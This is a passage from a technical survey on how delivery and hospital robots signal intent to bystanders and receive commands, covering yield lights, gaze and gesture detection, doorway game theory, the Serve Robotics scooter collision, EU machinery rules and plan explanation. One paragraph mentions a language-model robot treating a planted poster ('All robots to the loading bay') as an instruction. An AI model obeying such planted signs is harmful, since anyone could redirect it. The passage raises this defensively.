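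People need time to read projected detail. *Methods of Generating Emotional Movements and Methods of Transmitting Behavioral Intentions* describes how Matsumaru and colleagues compared four displays on a mobile robot. They recommended an arrow or a pair of eyes when people have to react quickly, and a light ray or projection when people need to know exactly where the robot will go. People also have to be able to see the floor where the projection lands. Bright sunlight washes out the projection, a crowd stands on it, and a nurse pushing a bed cannot see the floor in front of the bed.

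Augmented reality draws the robot's plans over a person's view of the room, so it doesn't need a floor to project onto. *ROS2MR* (2026) summarises an experiment by Rosen and colleagues in which 32 people judged whether a robot arm's planned motion would cause a collision. They were faster and more accurate when a headset drew the motion around the real arm than when they inspected it on a desktop screen. The headset view is useful to an operator checking a plan before the arm moves. *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021) applies the idea to mobile robots, so a person wearing a headset can see one coming from behind a wall.

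Larger benefits have come from factories, where workers can be required to wear equipment. *Augmented Reality Interfaces for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) cites a study by Hietanen and colleagues in which displaying the safety zones and what the arm was about to do cut the robot's idle time by more than half. The comparison was with a workstation where the person and the robot did not collaborate, so some of the reduction may have come from letting them work at the same time. Augmented reality can't reach bystanders such as hospital visitors, because the hospital can't make them wear headsets.

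### Does a car need a display?

Most research on explicit signals for bystanders concerns automated cars, where a driver no longer signals with glances and hand gestures. Researchers call the replacement for these signals an external human-machine interface. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviews 620 publications on the subject. Of these, 424 studied pedestrians, but only 28 dealt with vehicles that carry goods, including delivery robots. After a decade of work, researchers still disagree on whether cars need displays.

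The case against displays is that pedestrians never depended much on the driver. They decide when to cross mainly from a car's speed and distance. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) cites an argument by Moore and colleagues that removing the driver leaves no social void for a display to fill. Some companies act on that view. Tran and colleagues found no documented, widely deployed displays on Baidu Apollo's and Pony.ai's automated cars in China, which communicate mainly through motion. This shows that cars can operate without displays, but not that pedestrians find it easy to cross in front of them.

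Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, tested how well people read a car's ambiguous motion. Thirty people in virtual-reality headsets stood beside a single-lane road with a queue at a red light further along. A car approached at 48 km/h and slowed down, either to let the participant cross or to join the queue. When the car had no display, participants stepped out while it was between 39 and 6 metres away in 21 per cent of the trials where it was yielding and 11 per cent of those where it was joining the queue. They could therefore partly tell the two manoeuvres apart from the braking alone. Most preferred not to rely on the braking, and either crossed as soon as the previous car had passed or waited until this one had almost stopped.

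Supporters of displays argue that motion leaves too much doubt in such cases. Reviews collected by Tran and colleagues broadly agree that pedestrians sometimes need additional cues, but differ on whether those cues must be displays. *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles* reports that Schieben and colleagues concluded that displays are useful only where there are no traffic lights or pedestrian crossings.

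A hospital doorway has neither, and a robot's braking is also much less informative than a car's. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the yielding car braked at 2.43 m/s², so it slowed down for about five and a half seconds over some 37 metres. A robot that brakes from 1 m/s in 0.4 seconds covers only 20 centimetres, and a nurse who blinks can miss it. The argument that motion is enough is therefore weaker for small, slow robots, unless their designers make them brake earlier and more gently than they have to.

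*But Where Are You Going?!*, by Fraune and Knepper, draws on five studies at a large warehouse, where workers still paid most attention to how the robots moved, including how consistently. These workers see the same robots every day, so they have had time to learn what each movement means.

### Stepping out because the light is on

Lee and colleagues also fitted the car with lights that came on whenever it began to brake. One was a slowly pulsing cyan band that participants had never seen. The other was flashing headlights, which many British drivers use to signal that they are giving way, although the official rules do not recognise that meaning. The car was yielding in 24 of the 30 trials with each light. In the other six it was only slowing for the queue, so anyone who took the light to mean that the car was yielding was wrong.

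The cyan band had little effect on when people crossed. With the flashing headlights, they stepped out at the ambiguous distances in 34 per cent of trials when the car was yielding and 17 per cent when it was not. Eleven of the experiment's 14 virtual collisions happened with the flashing headlights. The collisions involved only five participants, so the rate among pedestrians in general is uncertain. Participants became more cautious as the trials went on, and nearly all the collisions happened in the first two of the three blocks.

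Kaleefathullah and colleagues got a stronger effect from an unfamiliar light because they told participants what it meant. Sixty people walked about in a room-sized simulator at the University of Leeds, with the road projected around them. Participants read in the consent form that the car was yielding when its white light band was on. For 36 trials, the light came on only when the car stopped for them, and when it stayed off, the car sometimes stopped and sometimes drove on.

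In the 37th trial, the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept going at 48 km/h and reached the crossing point in less than three seconds. The analysis covered 53 people, after the researchers left out seven who often walked in front of cars whatever the light did. Nineteen of the 53 were on the road as the car passed, and it hit some of them. Only four of the 53 had been on the road in any of the earlier trials in which the car drove on with its light off. Because of the light, people stepped into the road who would otherwise have waited to see whether the car was braking.

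The participants were arguably following their instructions, and a virtual car could not hurt them, so more of them might check the car's speed on a real street. But a light that works correctly can also put pedestrians in danger. Kaleefathullah and colleagues point out that a car might signal that it is yielding to someone further down the road, and a nearer pedestrian might think the signal is meant for them. Similarly, a visitor stepping out on one side of a door could misread a robot's "I will wait" signal meant for a nurse on the other side.

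Participants' trust fell sharply after the failure and recovered within a few trials, though not always fully. When the light failed again in the 50th trial, five of the 53 participants were on the road. All five were in a group whose light had always come on one second after the car began to brake, and none were in the group whose light had come on one second before. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suspect that the early light gave people time to check whether the car was really slowing down, and that they learned from the first failure to use that time. They caution that the result needs replication.

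People also say they would cross sooner in front of a car with a display. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), a survey about fully driverless cars, 8.5 per cent of respondents said they would cross immediately if the car had a display, compared with 0.65 per cent if it did not. About 80 per cent felt safer with the display, though feeling safer is an improvement only if the car is going to stop.

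Together, the two simulator experiments show that a light has little effect on people who have not learned what it means, but can override what they see the car doing once they have. Training bystanders therefore makes a signal more useful, but also more dangerous when it is wrong.

Careful wording solves only part of this. Tran and colleagues found broad agreement among reviews that a vehicle should describe its own behaviour instead of giving instructions, because telling everyone to "walk" may endanger some pedestrians. A robot should therefore signal "I am waiting" rather than "Go ahead". But the light in Leeds also described the car's behaviour, and people still stepped into the road in response to it.

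Making false signals less likely would help more. Engineers could wire a robot's waiting light to its brakes so that it lights up only while the brakes are holding the wheels. The planning software then couldn't turn the light on by mistake and drive off. A robot at walking pace can also stop within about 30 centimetres if its sensors detect someone stepping out, a safeguard that a car at 48 km/h largely lacks. This safeguard is less dependable with a loaded 400 kg cart, or with a scanner that misses a low wheelchair footrest.

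### When signals disagree

A robot's signals can contradict each other even when nothing is faulty, if different software controls its text and its motion. Cohen and colleagues included videos of such contradictions, such as the display showing a right turn while the robot's body leaned left. Viewers were less confident than when the signals matched, particularly when body movement conflicted with an explicit signal. But they were no less confident than viewers who had seen no signal, and their trust hardly fell. Many had apparently settled on one of the two signals without becoming suspicious of the robot. Contradictory signals therefore don't reliably warn people that something is wrong.

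A colour can seem to contradict a display's other signals even when it is meant to support them. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that participants split over a combination of signals that included red. Half took the red as a reminder to be careful, which reinforced the other signals, while the rest took it to mean danger or stop, which contradicted them. A designer who adds a red light to "I will wait for you" to urge caution could therefore stop half the people from going through the door.

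People who often meet unreliable signals stop relying on them. Lee and colleagues cite a comparison of drivers in Britain and in Malaysia, where turn indicators are less reliable. The British drivers relied heavily on the indicators, while the Malaysian drivers paid more attention to how the other vehicle moved. If one company's robots give unreliable signals, pedestrians may learn to ignore all robots' signals, which would protect them from false signals but also deprive them of the benefit of accurate ones.

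### People who cannot see, hear or read the signal

In the study by Cohen and colleagues, adding a matching signal did not improve accuracy, but the participants could evidently both see and hear the videos. A blind visitor would need speech to understand a robot that otherwise communicates only through text. Duplicating a message helps it reach different people, and an average over people who can use every channel will not show that benefit.

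*Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (Xu, Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues, 2026) tested visual signals and speech from automated cars in virtual reality, with 16 deaf or hard-of-hearing people and 16 hearing people. The car used no visual signal, an abstract light, or the light with text or a symbol, each with and without speech. The deaf and hard-of-hearing participants looked at the car for longer than the hearing participants did. Across the two groups, visual signals and speech both raised trust and the feeling of safety, but only visual signals led people to step into the road sooner. Deaf pedestrians often seek eye contact with drivers or gesture to them before crossing, so a driverless car removes a form of communication they rely on more than others do.

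Speech appears to be the best choice for blind people and those with low vision. Xu and colleagues describe a workshop by Colley and colleagues in which participants preferred speech to other sounds, and a follow-up in virtual reality that suggested a fuller message could reduce mental effort. That conflicts with the advice to keep a robot's phrases short. Someone who can see the doorway needs only "I will wait", but a blind person may also need to know where the robot is and that it has stopped. For people with intellectual disabilities, an online study by Haimerl and colleagues found that sound alone worked less well than visual signals or a combination of the two.

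A visitor who doesn't know the local language can't use the text or the speech. Chimes and symbols only partly avoid this problem. When Dey and colleagues played people a bell as a vehicle's signal, many heard a calm and friendly invitation, while others heard an urgent warning. Tran and colleagues report difficulties with symbols across cultures, too. If a robot can convey its message by stopping well clear of the door, that may serve this visitor better than anything on a screen.

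Researchers who work with disabled people largely agree that the remedy is to use several channels at once, but this has drawbacks for everyone else. In the study by Dey and colleagues that included the bell, combined signals worked no better than single ones, and some participants found them overwhelming. On a ward at night, a robot that speaks at every door will wake patients. It could display its message at every encounter and speak only when someone is close to its path, but then it would have to detect that person before it could help them.

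## What people must be able to tell the robot

A robot can display "I will wait for you" at a ward door and wait unnecessarily, because the nurse inside is changing a dressing and doesn't plan to come out. Its software has to estimate where she is going to choose the right message, then work out whether she received it. The robot also has to stop when she needs it to, even if its sensors show a clear path.

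### Movement and gaze

A robot can learn a good deal from how people walk, even when they aren't trying to communicate. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance* tested software that does this, both in simulation and on a real robot. The software forecasts a person's path 0.8 seconds ahead and uses their speed to decide whether they are walking through the door or holding it open. The robot gave way properly in 14 of 15 trials. In the other, someone walked through so quickly that the robot resumed its approach too early and had to detect them again.

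The robot drove straight through in 13 of 15 trials when a person held the door for it. In the other two, the door was only partly open, so the software classified it as closed and the robot went to press the door button. To the person holding the door, this would have looked like a refusal.

Estimating people's intent also helps robots navigate crowds. In simulation, the planner in *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) succeeded in 95 per cent of long runs, compared with 33 to 75 per cent for three other planners. But a robot can infer a decision from movement only once the person acts on it. If someone is standing still beside a door, the software can't use their speed to predict where they will go.

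Gaze can reveal the decision sooner. Li, Feng and Krueger (2026), in *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, had people in virtual reality cross the path of automated shuttles. Adding eye direction and facts about the encounter, such as the shuttle's angle of approach, reduced their model's error in predicting where people would end up by 8.47 per cent. Head direction, the usual substitute, missed some of this information when the shuttle approached at an acute angle. The gain is modest, and a headset measures eye direction far better than a robot's camera can.

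Sezer, Küçük and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze4HRI*, measured how accurately cameras can tell where people are looking. They filmed 52 people from a robot arm and ran five gaze-estimation methods on the videos. The best method was wrong by about 5 degrees on average when people looked at the camera, and by about 15 degrees when they looked steeply down at the near edge of a table. At three metres, an error of 5 degrees amounts to 26 centimetres, which is accurate enough to tell whether a nurse is looking at the robot or along the corridor. An error of 15 degrees amounts to 80 centimetres. No method handled steeply downward gaze well, and people look steeply down when they read a phone.

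### Gestures, speech, tags and touch

Software can easily miss a deliberate gesture such as a raised hand. *Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition* (Tran, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that processes images and text, on still frames from traffic videos. The model missed the gesture or gave an uncertain answer in 21 of the 23 clips that contained one. In 26 of the 46 clips without a gesture, it reported one or gave an uncertain answer. Most of the gestures it missed were small and quick, often at waist or chest height, and one researcher could not find a supposed nod even after several viewings.

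OpenAI has since released much stronger models, and the study was designed to find the causes of errors, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. Small gestures by people with their hands full will still be hard to detect. Detecting a gesture that nobody made is more dangerous than missing a real one. If the software interprets a hand adjusting a hat as "go ahead", the robot drives towards someone who has not given up her turn. It would be safer to require a second cue, such as that she has stopped walking.

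Speech can carry more detail, but much of what people say is clear only in context. In a test reported in *HEIR* (2026), a participant asked a robot to "bring me that thing" with a glasses case and a bottle of water on the table. Without data on where the person was looking, the robot picked up the wrong object. "Not that way" would be just as ambiguous in a corridor. On a ward, a robot could also overhear a nurse saying "go ahead" to a colleague and mistake it for a command.

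A hospital could give its staff radio tags, or vests that cameras detect easily. A tag works around corners, so a robot could slow down before a nurse reaches the door. The typical failure is that someone has no working tag, because the battery is flat, they left it on a desk, or they are a visitor who never had one. If the software treats "no tag" as "no person", tags make everyone without one less safe, so the software should use tags only to make a robot more cautious.

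Touch comes late, since the robot is already within arm's reach. Its force sensors can register a push, but not whether someone is moving it aside, leaning on it or stumbling. A robot can at least reply through the same channel. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, had 12 people steer a robot arm towards items on a desk, using a game controller or a hand-held haptic device. The software estimated which item they wanted. While it was unsure, it made the arm more sluggish the further they steered from its estimate, with a drag proportional to

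$$d = d_1 - d_2\cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the person's direction and the robot's intended direction, $d_1$ sets the overall drag, and $d_2$ grows with the software's confidence. With the study's settings and $d_2$ at half of $d_1$, an arm moving at 0.1 m/s meets 1 newton of drag if it is moving towards the estimated item and 3 newtons if it is moving directly away. Once the software is confident enough, it pulls the arm towards the item instead.

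People finished sooner than with ordinary assistance, and their commands agreed more closely with the robot's. Ten of the 12 participants preferred this version. When people kept switching between items, ordinary assistance produced more disagreement than no assistance, probably because they could not tell what the software had inferred. However, nobody pushed the robot's body, and nine of the 12 had a background in robotics. Researchers would still have to test whether a nurse who pushes a delivery robot takes its resistance to mean that it is staying where it is. A robot that has pinned someone against a wall must not resist at all when pushed.

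### Has the message arrived?

Bystanders rarely tell a robot explicitly that they have understood its signal, so its software has to infer this from what they do next. The software should look for reactions that people seldom show unless they have received the message, because these are much better evidence than others. Suppose the robot signals "I will wait", and 90 per cent of people who understand this walk on, but so do 60 per cent of those who have not noticed it. If the software starts with a 50 per cent probability that a bystander understood, seeing her walk on raises it to only 60 per cent. Now suppose the robot signals "I am coming through", and 80 per cent of people who understand step back, compared with 5 per cent of those who don't. From the same starting point, seeing her step back raises the probability to 94 per cent.

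A glance at the robot is weaker evidence, since someone can look at a sign without reading it. It is also unreliable for some people. *Gaze-Aware Task Progression Detection Framework for Human-Robot Interaction Using RGB Cameras* (2026) describes a robot that guided 17 people through tasks page by page and treated a look back at its face as the signal to go on. This worked less than half the time for four of them. Glasses and reflected sunlight interfered with the software in some cases, and three participants rarely looked back.

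If no look came within ten seconds, the robot moved on to the next page anyway. This is reasonable for a page of instructions, because showing one too early does little harm. At a doorway, the robot should treat silence as a refusal. If it has asked for the nurse's turn and she doesn't react, she may not have noticed. It should stay where it is, repeat the message once through another channel, and then let her pass or take another route. If it is still stuck, it can call a person. At Serve Robotics, a robot that cannot go on alerts a remote supervisor, who guides it (Streeter, 2026, *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice*).

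### Dialogue joined to the safety layer

In most robots, the software that talks to people is separate from the software that limits speed near them. The robot then slows down or stops beside someone who could easily have moved, had she known that she was in its way. Ferrari, Pupa and Secchi (2024), in *Collaborative Conversation in Safe Multimodal Human-Robot Collaboration*, joined the two. Their safety layer uses the separation distance from ISO/TS 15066, solved for the speed at which the robot may approach a person:

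$$v_{rh} \le \sqrt{v_h^2 + (a\,T_r)^2 - 2a\,(C + Z_d + Z_r - S_p)} - a\,T_r - v_h$$

$S_p$ is now the current distance between the person and the robot, $v_h$ the person's speed towards the robot, $a$ the robot's maximum braking and $T_r$ its reaction time. $C$, $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are the allowances for reach and measurement errors. Suppose a robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2.5 m/s², and the allowances total 0.2 metres. If a person stands still 0.3 metres away, the robot may approach at 0.5 m/s. If she stands 0.2 metres further back, it may approach at 1 m/s.

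A simulator runs a virtual copy of the robot ahead of the real one, using the person's current position and speed. If the virtual robot takes much longer than planned to finish its movement, the real one warns her by voice. She can then move, or answer with speech and gestures, for example by pointing and saying where to put an object. The warning doesn't change the speed limit, so if she ignores it, the robot slows down just as it would have without one.

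Twelve people assembled Lego parts with a robot arm, once with this system and once with an earlier one that also supported two-way communication but kept safety in a separate lower layer. With this system, the average completion time fell from 196 to 150 seconds, and the robot's idle time fell from 70 to 35 seconds. The slow runs largely disappeared, and the standard deviation of the completion time fell from 36 to 13 seconds.

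The new system had both a better dialogue and the simulator, and the comparison does not separate their effects. Because both versions obeyed the same safety limits, talking saved time but did not replace any protection. The method also suits operators better than bystanders. After the first word or gesture, the software collects further input for two seconds before it interprets the command, which is too long for a nurse about to meet the robot in a doorway.

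### Chicken at the doorway

When the nurse and the robot both need to go through the doorway, they are playing what game theorists call chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Suppose that whoever lets the other through loses 2 seconds, that each loses 1 second if both hesitate, and that meeting in the doorway is as bad for each as losing $U$ seconds.

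| | Nurse goes | Nurse waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot goes** | Each loses $U$ | Robot loses 0, nurse loses 2 |
| **Robot waits** | Robot loses 2, nurse loses 0 | Each loses 1 |

If the robot goes with probability $q$, going costs the nurse $qU$ on average, and waiting costs her $2q + (1-q) = 1 + q$. She does better to wait only if

$$q > \frac{1}{U-1}$$

A robot that always yields has $q = 0$, so the nurse never needs to give way, and on a busy ward the freezing robot problem returns. If a collision is as bad as losing 100 seconds, the robot needs to go only slightly more than 1 per cent of the time to make it worthwhile for her to wait. But the nurse can reason in the same way. When neither can gain by changing how often they wait, each waits 99 per cent of the time, so both wait in 98 per cent of their meetings and can end up in deadlock without either making a mistake.

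In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested the game with a real one-seat vehicle and 27 people, who each crossed its path 20 times. Every half second, the vehicle's software chose between full and half speed. It became more likely to choose half speed as the vehicle and pedestrian got closer, but was never certain to. The researchers had programmed it to treat a collision as being as bad as losing 100 seconds. The pedestrians' behaviour fitted a loss of only 3 seconds, and they won 57 per cent of the encounters. With $U = 3$ in the doorway game, the nurse waits only if the robot goes more than half the time.

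The participants knew that a person on board could stop the vehicle. That person had to stop it three times, and each time the pedestrian admitted to testing them on purpose. A delivery robot with reliable automatic brakes encourages the same behaviour. However, the experiment was artificial, because the vehicle moved at 0.2 m/s and participants had to take small steps in a straight line. The 3-second figure may also partly reflect the discomfort of a near miss.

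Soni and Fox suggest that such discomfort could replace the risk of a collision as the vehicle's threat. That would be a poor choice for a ward because it would frighten patients. A robot could use delay instead, entering the doorway slowly, stopping if anyone comes close, and then staying put rather than backing out. If blocking each other delays both of them by 5 seconds, the nurse has reason to wait once the robot holds its place in more than a quarter of meetings. The robot should still always make room for a patient on a trolley.

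The game also shows which signals people can believe. "I will wait" is credible, because a robot that intended to go would gain nothing by inviting the nurse into its path. "I am coming through" is less credible, because the robot is better off if she waits, whether or not it intends to go. She can believe it only if robots that send this signal usually go.

People learn from experience how a robot will behave, and a few meetings can mislead them. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) models a car and a pedestrian who judges it by its past behaviour. In its example, the pedestrian should wait if the car drives on more than half the time. If it drives on 60 per cent of the time, there is a 35 per cent chance that after three meetings she has mostly seen it stop, and she will then step out. If it drives on 90 per cent of the time, the chance is only 3 per cent. A simple rule, such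 as "whoever reaches the door first goes first", is therefore better than a nearly even mix of yielding and going first. A first-time visitor has no experience of the robot, so it should yield to him clearly.

A robot may yield more clearly by getting out of the way than by stopping. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), a study of robots in evacuations, found that in narrow spaces people preferred a robot that hid out of the way to one that froze. They least liked a robot that took the shortest path.

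### The collision in West Hollywood

On 12 September 2025, Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, met a Serve Robotics delivery robot while riding his mobility scooter in West Hollywood, and filmed the encounter. The Star's *A delivery robot collided with a disabled man on LA street* (2025) reports that the robot repeatedly swerved into his path and braked, and that his scooter ran into it. "Everywhere that I moved, it blocks," Chaney said. According to ABC7's *Delivery robot hits man on mobility scooter in West Hollywood* (2025), he also said the robot then backed into him.

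Serve Robotics agreed that its system, "designed to predict pedestrians' intentions and yield right of way", had instead impeded the man in the mobility scooter. It said the robot then came to a full stop, its fail-safe state, because it had sensed someone close by. In another statement, quoted in Inside Edition's *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash* (2025), it said the robot stopped "after attempting to cede the right of way". The company did not mention reversing in either statement.

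Both accounts would fit what happens when two people try to pass each other and both step aside in the same direction. If the software predicted that Chaney would pass on the left and steered right to make room, just as he turned right, each correction would have blocked him again. The company has not published the data that could confirm this. Chaney could see the robot, but he had no way to tell it to stay where it was while he went round. He could probably have passed more easily if the robot had stood still at the first sign of confusion.

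The stop contributed to the collision because Chaney was accelerating to get round the robot. Streeter writes that Serve's robots brake at roughly half the acceleration of gravity, which stops a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s within about 0.3 seconds and 23 centimetres. He says a focused person takes just under a second to react, and a scooter at that speed covers almost 1.5 metres in that time. Hard braking protects a person in front of the robot but can endanger someone close behind it.

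Serve Robotics now promises in *Accessibility* that its robots will yield to people with mobility aids or pull off the pavement "rather than requiring anyone to move". The robots carry a customer service number in raised letters and braille. People can call it to report a robot that blocks a ramp, but a call is too slow to settle an encounter that lasts a few seconds.

### Whose commands count?

A robot should accept "stop" from anybody, but instructions about its task only from operators. The person about to be hit must be able to stop the robot, and a false "stop" usually just delays it by a few minutes. A false "go" can injure someone, and if the robot took task instructions from everyone, a passer-by could send it anywhere. When a bystander says "go ahead", the robot should take this only as giving up her own turn, not as permission to drive past the patient behind her.

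Pranksters will abuse the stop command, and a thief could use it to hold a robot still. The robot could therefore treat a stranger's command as temporary and alert its remote operator if the stranger keeps repeating it.

Police officers and firefighters must be able to order a robot out of the way, not just tell it to stop. In the same month as Chaney's collision, someone filmed a Serve robot blocking a fire engine on a call in Hollywood, where stopping the robot would have made things worse. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (2025) argues that automated vehicles must be able to obey an officer directing traffic, but notes that the meaning of gestures varies between countries. Uniforms are also easy to imitate. A robot could safely clear the way for anyone who seems to be an officer, but have its remote operator confirm unusual orders,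 such as opening its drawers.

People also give commands through signs and barriers, which apply even when nobody is there to enforce them. AI Incident Database's *Serve Robotics* lists a 2022 case in which a delivery robot rolled through a crime scene that police had taped off. Robots should respect such restrictions, but a robot that uses a language model to read its surroundings might also treat a poster with the words "All robots to the loading bay" as an instruction. A sensible rule is to let signs close routes but never open them or set new tasks. Someone could still strand a robot with a fake "No entry" sign, but this would rarely be dangerous.

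### Stop commands and lost connections

Under section 1.2.4 of Annex III of the European Union's machinery regulation, a machine needs a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, and stopping takes priority over starting. Emergency stop devices must be clearly visible and quick to reach. Once someone has pressed one, the machine must stay stopped until a person deliberately releases the device. Releasing it must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted. Emergency stop devices must back up other safeguards, not replace them.

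Section 3.3.3 states that section 1.2.4 "does not apply to the travelling function", so the rules on stop controls cover a delivery robot's arm but do not guarantee the nurse a button that halts an approaching robot. For driving, an autonomous machine must either stay in an enclosed, protected zone or have devices that detect people and obstacles nearby, or both if the risks require it. In a corridor, the nurse's protection therefore depends on the robot detecting her body. A robot that can do this may still not recognise her raised hand or her shout, and the manufacturer decides whether to add a button that stops the robot while it is driving.

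Stricter rules apply to remote control. Remote-controlled machines must respond only to the intended control units and must stop automatically if the driver loses control or if no validation signal arrives within a set time. A longer wait increases the stopping distance. A robot moving at 1 m/s that waits 0.5 seconds for the missing signal, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes for 0.4 seconds will travel 0.8 metres before it stops.

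The regulation allows an autonomous machine's remote supervisor only to start it, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only while the supervisor can see where it is working. The machine must not be able to operate unless this supervisory function is active. Under section 1.2.6, a lost connection must not create a hazard, start the machine unexpectedly or prevent it from stopping after a stop command.

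These requirements can conflict. If the hospital's wireless network fails while a robot is in a ward doorway, stopping immediately satisfies the rule on supervision but may trap a patient whose bed has to come out. Driving on for two metres would clear the doorway, but the robot would be moving unsupervised. The regulation requires an autonomous machine's control system to perform its safety functions by itself, which suggests that the manufacturer could build in a short, slow move to a safe place. A simpler precaution is to keep the robot from entering a doorway until it has a working connection and enough free floor on the far side to clear it.

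## What an explanation is, and how it differs from an announcement

When a robot at a doorway says "I will wait for you," it is making an announcement, a message about what it is doing or will do. The announcement is useful even though it gives no reason for waiting. An explanation changes how a person understands the situation so that the robot's action makes sense to her.

Sakai and Nagai illustrate explanation with their drink-fetching household robot. Its owner asks for a cold fizzy drink, and the robot sets off towards the pantry instead of the refrigerator. If she asks what it is doing, it can say that it is getting a drink from the pantry. If she asks how, when the pantry drinks are warm, it can say that it will pour one into a cup and add ice. If she asks why, it can answer "Your younger brother drank it this morning", or say that she will then have a cold drink when she goes out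 later.

### What, how and why

Sakai and Nagai take the three questions from Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which ranks them by the reasoning they require. Answering "what" requires facts. Answering "how" requires identifying the causes without which an event would not have happened. "Why" is the hardest, because it requires imagining other causes and working out whether the event would still have happened. In the drink example, "what" also comes first in time, because the owner cannot wonder why the robot is going to the pantry until she knows that it is going there. She may learn this from its motion without having to ask.

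The two answers to "why" reflect a distinction between "how come" and "what for" that Miller takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Planets are round because of physics, while ball bearings are round because their designers wanted them to roll. Likewise, the brother's thirst is a cause of the robot's trip to the pantry, and the outing later in the day is a purpose.

Sakai and Nagai consider "what for" particularly important. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) found that people rated explanations that gave a car's purpose above those that described what would have made it act differently. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that a purpose stays informative when circumstances change. For example, someone who intends to drive home will take another road if the usual one is closed.

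A robot can't give whichever answer people prefer, though, because the two answers describe different situations. If the brother drank the last cold can, there is none in the refrigerator. If the robot is planning for the outing, there may still be a cold can, which it is saving for her.

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, note that "why" questions usually mean "Why this rather than that?" Here the owner is asking why the robot is going to the pantry rather than the refrigerator, so the robot can leave out everything that would have been the same on a trip to the refrigerator, such as its charged battery and her request. Someone else in the house, who had expected the robot to be vacuuming, could ask "Why are you going to the pantry?" in the same words, and the right answer would then be the owner's request.

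### A mismatch between two plans

In their formal account, Sakai and Nagai write planning as

$$\mathbb{A}: \Pi \times \tau \to \pi$$

Here $\Pi$ is a model of the situation, containing the possible states of the world, the available actions, and each action's effects and cost. The planning method $\mathbb{A}$ produces the plan $\pi$, which must satisfy the condition $\tau$, such as having the lowest cost.

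The robot plans with its own model, $\Pi^R$, and arrives at the plan $\pi^R$. It also keeps an estimate of the user's model, $\Pi^R_U$, from which it can work out the plan she expects. If the two plans differ, she has reason to ask "why". An explanation $\epsilon$ is information that removes the difference:

$$\Pi^R_U + \epsilon \to \hat{\Pi}^R_U \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{A}^R_U: \hat{\Pi}^R_U \times \tau^R_U \to \pi^R$$

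The first part adds the information to the robot's estimate of the user's model, which gives the updated model $\hat{\Pi}^R_U$. The second part requires that the user would arrive at the robot's plan when planning with the updated model.

This idea comes from Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They objected that earlier software justified its plans only in terms of its own model, a "soliloquy" that helps nobody whose model is different. They call an explanation complete if

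$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{\mathcal{M}}) = C^*_{\widehat{\mathcal{M}}}$$

The left side is the cost of the robot's plan $\pi^*$ in the user's updated model $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}$, and the right side is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. When they are equal, the user has no better plan to suggest. The smallest set of facts that makes them equal is a minimally complete explanation. Their example is Fetch, a one-armed robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. To someone who doesn't know this, tucking in the arm looks like a waste of time. One fact, that the robot can drive only with its arm tucked in, is enough to justify the plan.

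### The drink example in numbers

Suppose there are three ways to get the owner a cold drink. The robot can take one from the kitchen refrigerator, fetch a warm one from the pantry and add ice, or go to a second refrigerator in the garage. The best plan is the quickest. The robot's model differs from its estimate of the owner's model in four facts:

1. The kitchen refrigerator has no fizzy drinks left.
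2. There is ice in the pantry freezer.
3. A chair in front of the kitchen refrigerator adds 20 seconds to that trip.
4. The hall floor has dried, so the robot can take a short cut to the pantry and save 20 seconds.

The owner thinks there is no ice, so she believes a can from the pantry would need 20 minutes in the freezer. The table shows how many seconds she would expect each plan to take, depending on what she hears.

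| What the robot tells her | Kitchen refrigerator | Pantry | Garage | Plan she would choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 1,300 | 150 | Kitchen refrigerator |
| "I am going to the pantry" | 40 | 1,300 | 150 | Kitchen refrigerator |
| Fact 1 | Impossible | 1,300 | 150 | Garage |
| Fact 2 | 40 | 100 | 150 | Kitchen refrigerator |
| Facts 1 and 2 | Impossible | 100 | 150 | Pantry |
| All four facts | Impossible | 80 | 150 | Pantry |

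Facts 1 and 2 together are the smallest explanation. The chair and the short cut affect some of the times but never change which plan is best. Of the 16 combinations of the four facts, only the four that include both 1 and 2 make the pantry the best plan. The robot could therefore say, "There are no cold ones left, but we have ice." This answers both "why" and "how", which fits Sakai and Nagai's remark that "why" questions can take the place of "how" questions.

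The brother isn't among the four facts, but mentioning him works because the owner can infer that the cold drinks are gone. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) describes a similar case. Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, she answers that she was just in Rome, and he infers that it was sunny there. The answer fails if he knows that it rained in Rome all week, or if he already knew about the trip. "Your younger brother drank it this morning" would likewise fail if the owner believed there had been two cans.

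The shortest explanation can also stop working when the user learns more about the robot. If Fetch's user finds out that the robot also has to lower its torso, she will expect a separate movement, because she doesn't know that tucking in the arm lowers the torso too. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation that holds whatever else the user learns about the robot's model. In the drink example, the short explanation already does this, since learning about the chair or the short cut wouldn't change her mind.

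### Why an announcement does not explain

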